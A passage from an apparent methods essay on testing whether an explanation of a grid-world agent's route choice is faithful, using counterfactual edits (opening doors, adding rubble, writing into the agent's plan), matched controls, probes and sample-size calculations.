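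### Adding an obstacle that B's rule doesn't cover

To separate A from B, we need a blockage other than a shut door. We leave the door open, so that A and B would normally take the short route, and put rubble on that route. In the control condition, the rubble lies beside it. The agents have learned in open rooms that they can't cross rubble, but have never encountered it at a fork. Without that earlier experience, A might fail only because its world model didn't predict that rubble would stop it.

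| Agent | Went long, rubble on the route | Went long, rubble beside the route | Score | 95% interval (simple formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 of 200 | 14 of 200 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.75 |
| B | 16 of 200 | 14 of 200 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| C | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0 | Not usable |

B walks up to the rubble and gets stuck. An accurate explanation of its original choice would be "It took the long route because the door was shut", with no mention of foresight. C's score of 0 means something different from B's, because C avoids the rubble every time but would have taken the long route anyway.

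The fork resembles the detour experiments that the psychologist Edward Tolman made famous. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) describes how experimenters blocked the shortest path to a goal and checked whether rats took the second shortest, then adapts the idea for people in a grid world where a random accident may block a route. A third route would improve our test too, because the agent would have to pick the better of the two routes left after ruling one out. With only two routes, ruling one out is enough to pick the right one.

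### Changing the forecast itself

The first two edits changed the scene, and with it everything the agent could compute from it. For the third edit, we leave the door open and the route clear, but write "short route blocked" into the agent's internal plan, as Bush and colleagues wrote routes into their Sokoban network. As a control, we add a random vector of the same size.

A now takes the long route in 160 of 200 cases, compared with 18 of 200 for the control, which gives it a score of 0.71. It avoids a clear route because its plan represents that route as blocked. C takes the long route in every case, so its score is 0 again.

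B needs more care because it has no plan to write into. If a shut door is the only thing that blocks the short route in the training data, a probe trained on B's activations to detect "short route blocked" will find B's "door shut" signal. Adding that signal's direction to the activations would send B the long way and make it look like a planner. We therefore train the probe on scenes where rubble sometimes blocks the short route and the door is sometimes shut on a route that doesn't matter. With those data, the probe finds nothing useful in B, and adding its direction sends B the long way in 20 of 200 cases, compared with 18 for the control.

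This edit shows that a forecast of a blockage is enough to send A the long way. But the explanation was about a fork where the door really was shut. To test the dependence claim there, we go back to that fork and write "short route clear". A turns towards the shut door, while C still takes the long route. Because A can see the door, its search may restore the correct forecast within a tick or two, so we repeat the edit until A makes its first move.

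When Bush and colleagues varied the strength of such edits, weak edits didn't change what the network represented, and very strong ones reduced success, probably by pushing the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. We should therefore choose the strength on forks that we don't use in the final test.

### Which test supports which claim

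The table adds one more test, which is to read the agent's plan from a search log or with probes.

| Test | A | B | C | Agents it separates | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the next moves | Correct | Correct | Correct | None | Forecast |
| Open the door | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 | C from A and B | Dependence, but only on the door |
| Put rubble on the route | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0 | A from B and C | Dependence on a blocked route; representation, indirectly |
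| Read the plan | Two routes with values | No routes | Two routes with values | B from A and C | Representation; evaluation, in part |
| Write "short route blocked" | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0 | A from B and C | Dependence on the forecast |

Only the plan reading shows that C searches. From its behaviour alone, C looks like an agent that has learned to take the long route at every fork. With the reading, we can give a better explanation: "It found the short route blocked, but it would have taken the long one anyway."

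The evaluation claim has the weakest support. The reading shows that A has a value for each route, but not that A chooses its turn by comparing them. To test this, we can leave the short route's forecast at 6.6 and raise the long route's in steps from 4.9. If A does compare them, it should start taking the long route once that route's forecast passes 6.6, even though nothing blocks the short one.

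### A rule that could imitate A

Suppose a fourth agent, D, has learned a broader rule than B's: take the long route if anything impassable lies on the short one. D applies this rule in a single pass, without simulating either route. It switches routes when we open the door, and it avoids the rubble. It also responds to the internal edit, because "short route blocked" is the signal its rule uses. D could therefore match A on all three scores.

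Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* how closely a fixed rule can resemble planning. In their simulations of a simplified two-step task, one agent learned a separate preference for each combination of the last state it reached and whether it received a reward there. This gave it rules such as "after a reward in the state that A usually leads to, choose A". The agent never used a model of the task, yet the standard analysis, and an improved version of it, would have classed its behaviour as model-based. It also collected more reward than an ordinary model-free learner, so training could favour such rules.

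To tell A from D, we have to look at how each network arrives at "short route blocked". If A builds routes step by step, as DRC does, we should find partial routes that grow from tick to tick, and A should need more ticks to detect a blockage near the end of the short route than one near the start. We could also erase the part of A's route between the fork and the blockage, which we couldn't do in D because it has no partial routes. The signal from the blockage should then no longer reach the fork, as happened in DRC when researchers stopped negative activation from spreading back from a wall.

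A and D also differ in whether routes compete. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a level where a box had two equally good routes to its target. Normally the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within about two steps, but when the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both stayed active. A similar cut should leave two plans active in A but not in D, which represents no second plan. The value edit also helps distinguish them, since D has no value for the long route. But a network could fail that test and still plan, because DRC usually takes whichever route it finishes planning first, without comparing their lengths.

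The difference between A and D is less clear on harder maps. To choose correctly among any number of routes, with blockages anywhere, a rule would have to work out which squares connect to the goal, which is much of what a search does. It still wouldn't form a plan unless it represented a sequence of actions. "It took the long route because the short one was blocked" is an accurate explanation of D's choice, but "It took the long route because it foresaw being stopped" is not. The second explanation is justified for A once we have found the growing routes and shown that the turn depends on them.

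### Choosing decisions and edits beforehand

A tester who tries many edits and reports the best result can make almost any explanation look good. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people and language models predict a model's answers, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. The tester should therefore fix the edits, the controls and the passing score before anyone sees the results. For example, we might require the lower end of the interval to be above 0.5 for each edit.

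The forks should be a random sample of those where the explainer gave this explanation, including forks where the agent's plan and its action differ. We also need forks where the explainer gave another reason, to check that it cites the door only where the door matters. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness in a similar way, as the agreement between how much a concept affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite that concept. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) correlates how much an edit shifts the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentions what changed. Probabilities also reveal influences too small to change the choice. If opening the door raised the chance of going short from 5% to 40%, the door would matter even though the agent still usually went long.

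*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied this approach to eight models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed one object from each image and compared the answers and explanations before and after. The explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal greatly changed the answer probabilities, and mentioned one whose removal changed them little. Under a simpler score, an explanation failed only if the top answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the object. Many models scored almost perfectly on it because edits that left the top answer unchanged could never count as failures.

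The same study shows how to match a control to an edit. An image editor leaves traces that might change an answer even if the missing object doesn't matter, so the researchers also ran images through the editor with instructions to preserve the content. This shifted the answers less than removing an object did. At the fork, the matching control is opening the second door. We also have to check that opening the first door doesn't change anything else important, for instance by revealing a reward behind it. Atrey and colleagues call an edit with such side effects a "fat-hand" intervention, and give the example of teleporting the player to a new position.

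Edits also have to produce scenes that could occur, and checking for this can mean discarding a lot of data. In the image study, 36% of candidate pairs from one dataset and 41% from the other passed the automatic filters. When the researchers checked 141 random examples by hand, both the edit and its description were correct in 88%. A simulator that lets us open a door directly avoids most such errors. We should still report how many forks we discarded and why, since the discarded ones may be the hardest to explain.

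### How many forks to test

The number of forks depends on the smallest effect we want to detect. Adapting Miller's formula to two separate sets of forks, the number needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If 7% of control edits send an agent the long way, detecting a rise to 16% takes about 190 forks per set, and detecting a rise to 12% takes about 535. Our 200 forks are therefore plenty for A's large scores, but they could easily miss a small effect of the rubble on B.

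These figures assume that the forks are independent. If we made ours by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, as Bush and colleagues did with their levels, and all eight versions of each design gave the same result, we would in effect have only 25 forks per set. A's interval for the door test would widen from 0.73–0.85 to roughly 0.62–0.96. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. He proposes calculating the standard error from groups of related questions, which here would be groups of forks with the same design.

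If an agent chooses at random between moves, we can run each fork several times and treat the average as one result. We shouldn't lower the temperature to remove the randomness, because that would change the policy we are trying to explain. We could also apply both edits to the same forks, which Miller recommends because it usually narrows the interval. For A's door test, it would narrow the interval only slightly, since so few forks respond to the control edit, but it would rule out accidental differences between the two sets of forks.

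### When the internals are closed

A company may let outsiders run its agent without giving them access to its activations. The tester can still forecast moves, open doors, add several kinds of obstacle and give the agent extra time to think. If the agent responds as A does, the tester can report that the agent took the long route because the short one was blocked. The tester should list the representation and evaluation claims, and dependence on a forecast, as untested rather than failed, because the agent might be A or D.

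The report should also give the raw counts for each edit and its control, the interval, the number of independent designs and the exact wording of the explanation. If a user asked about a particular fork, the tester should run the edits there too and report that result separately.
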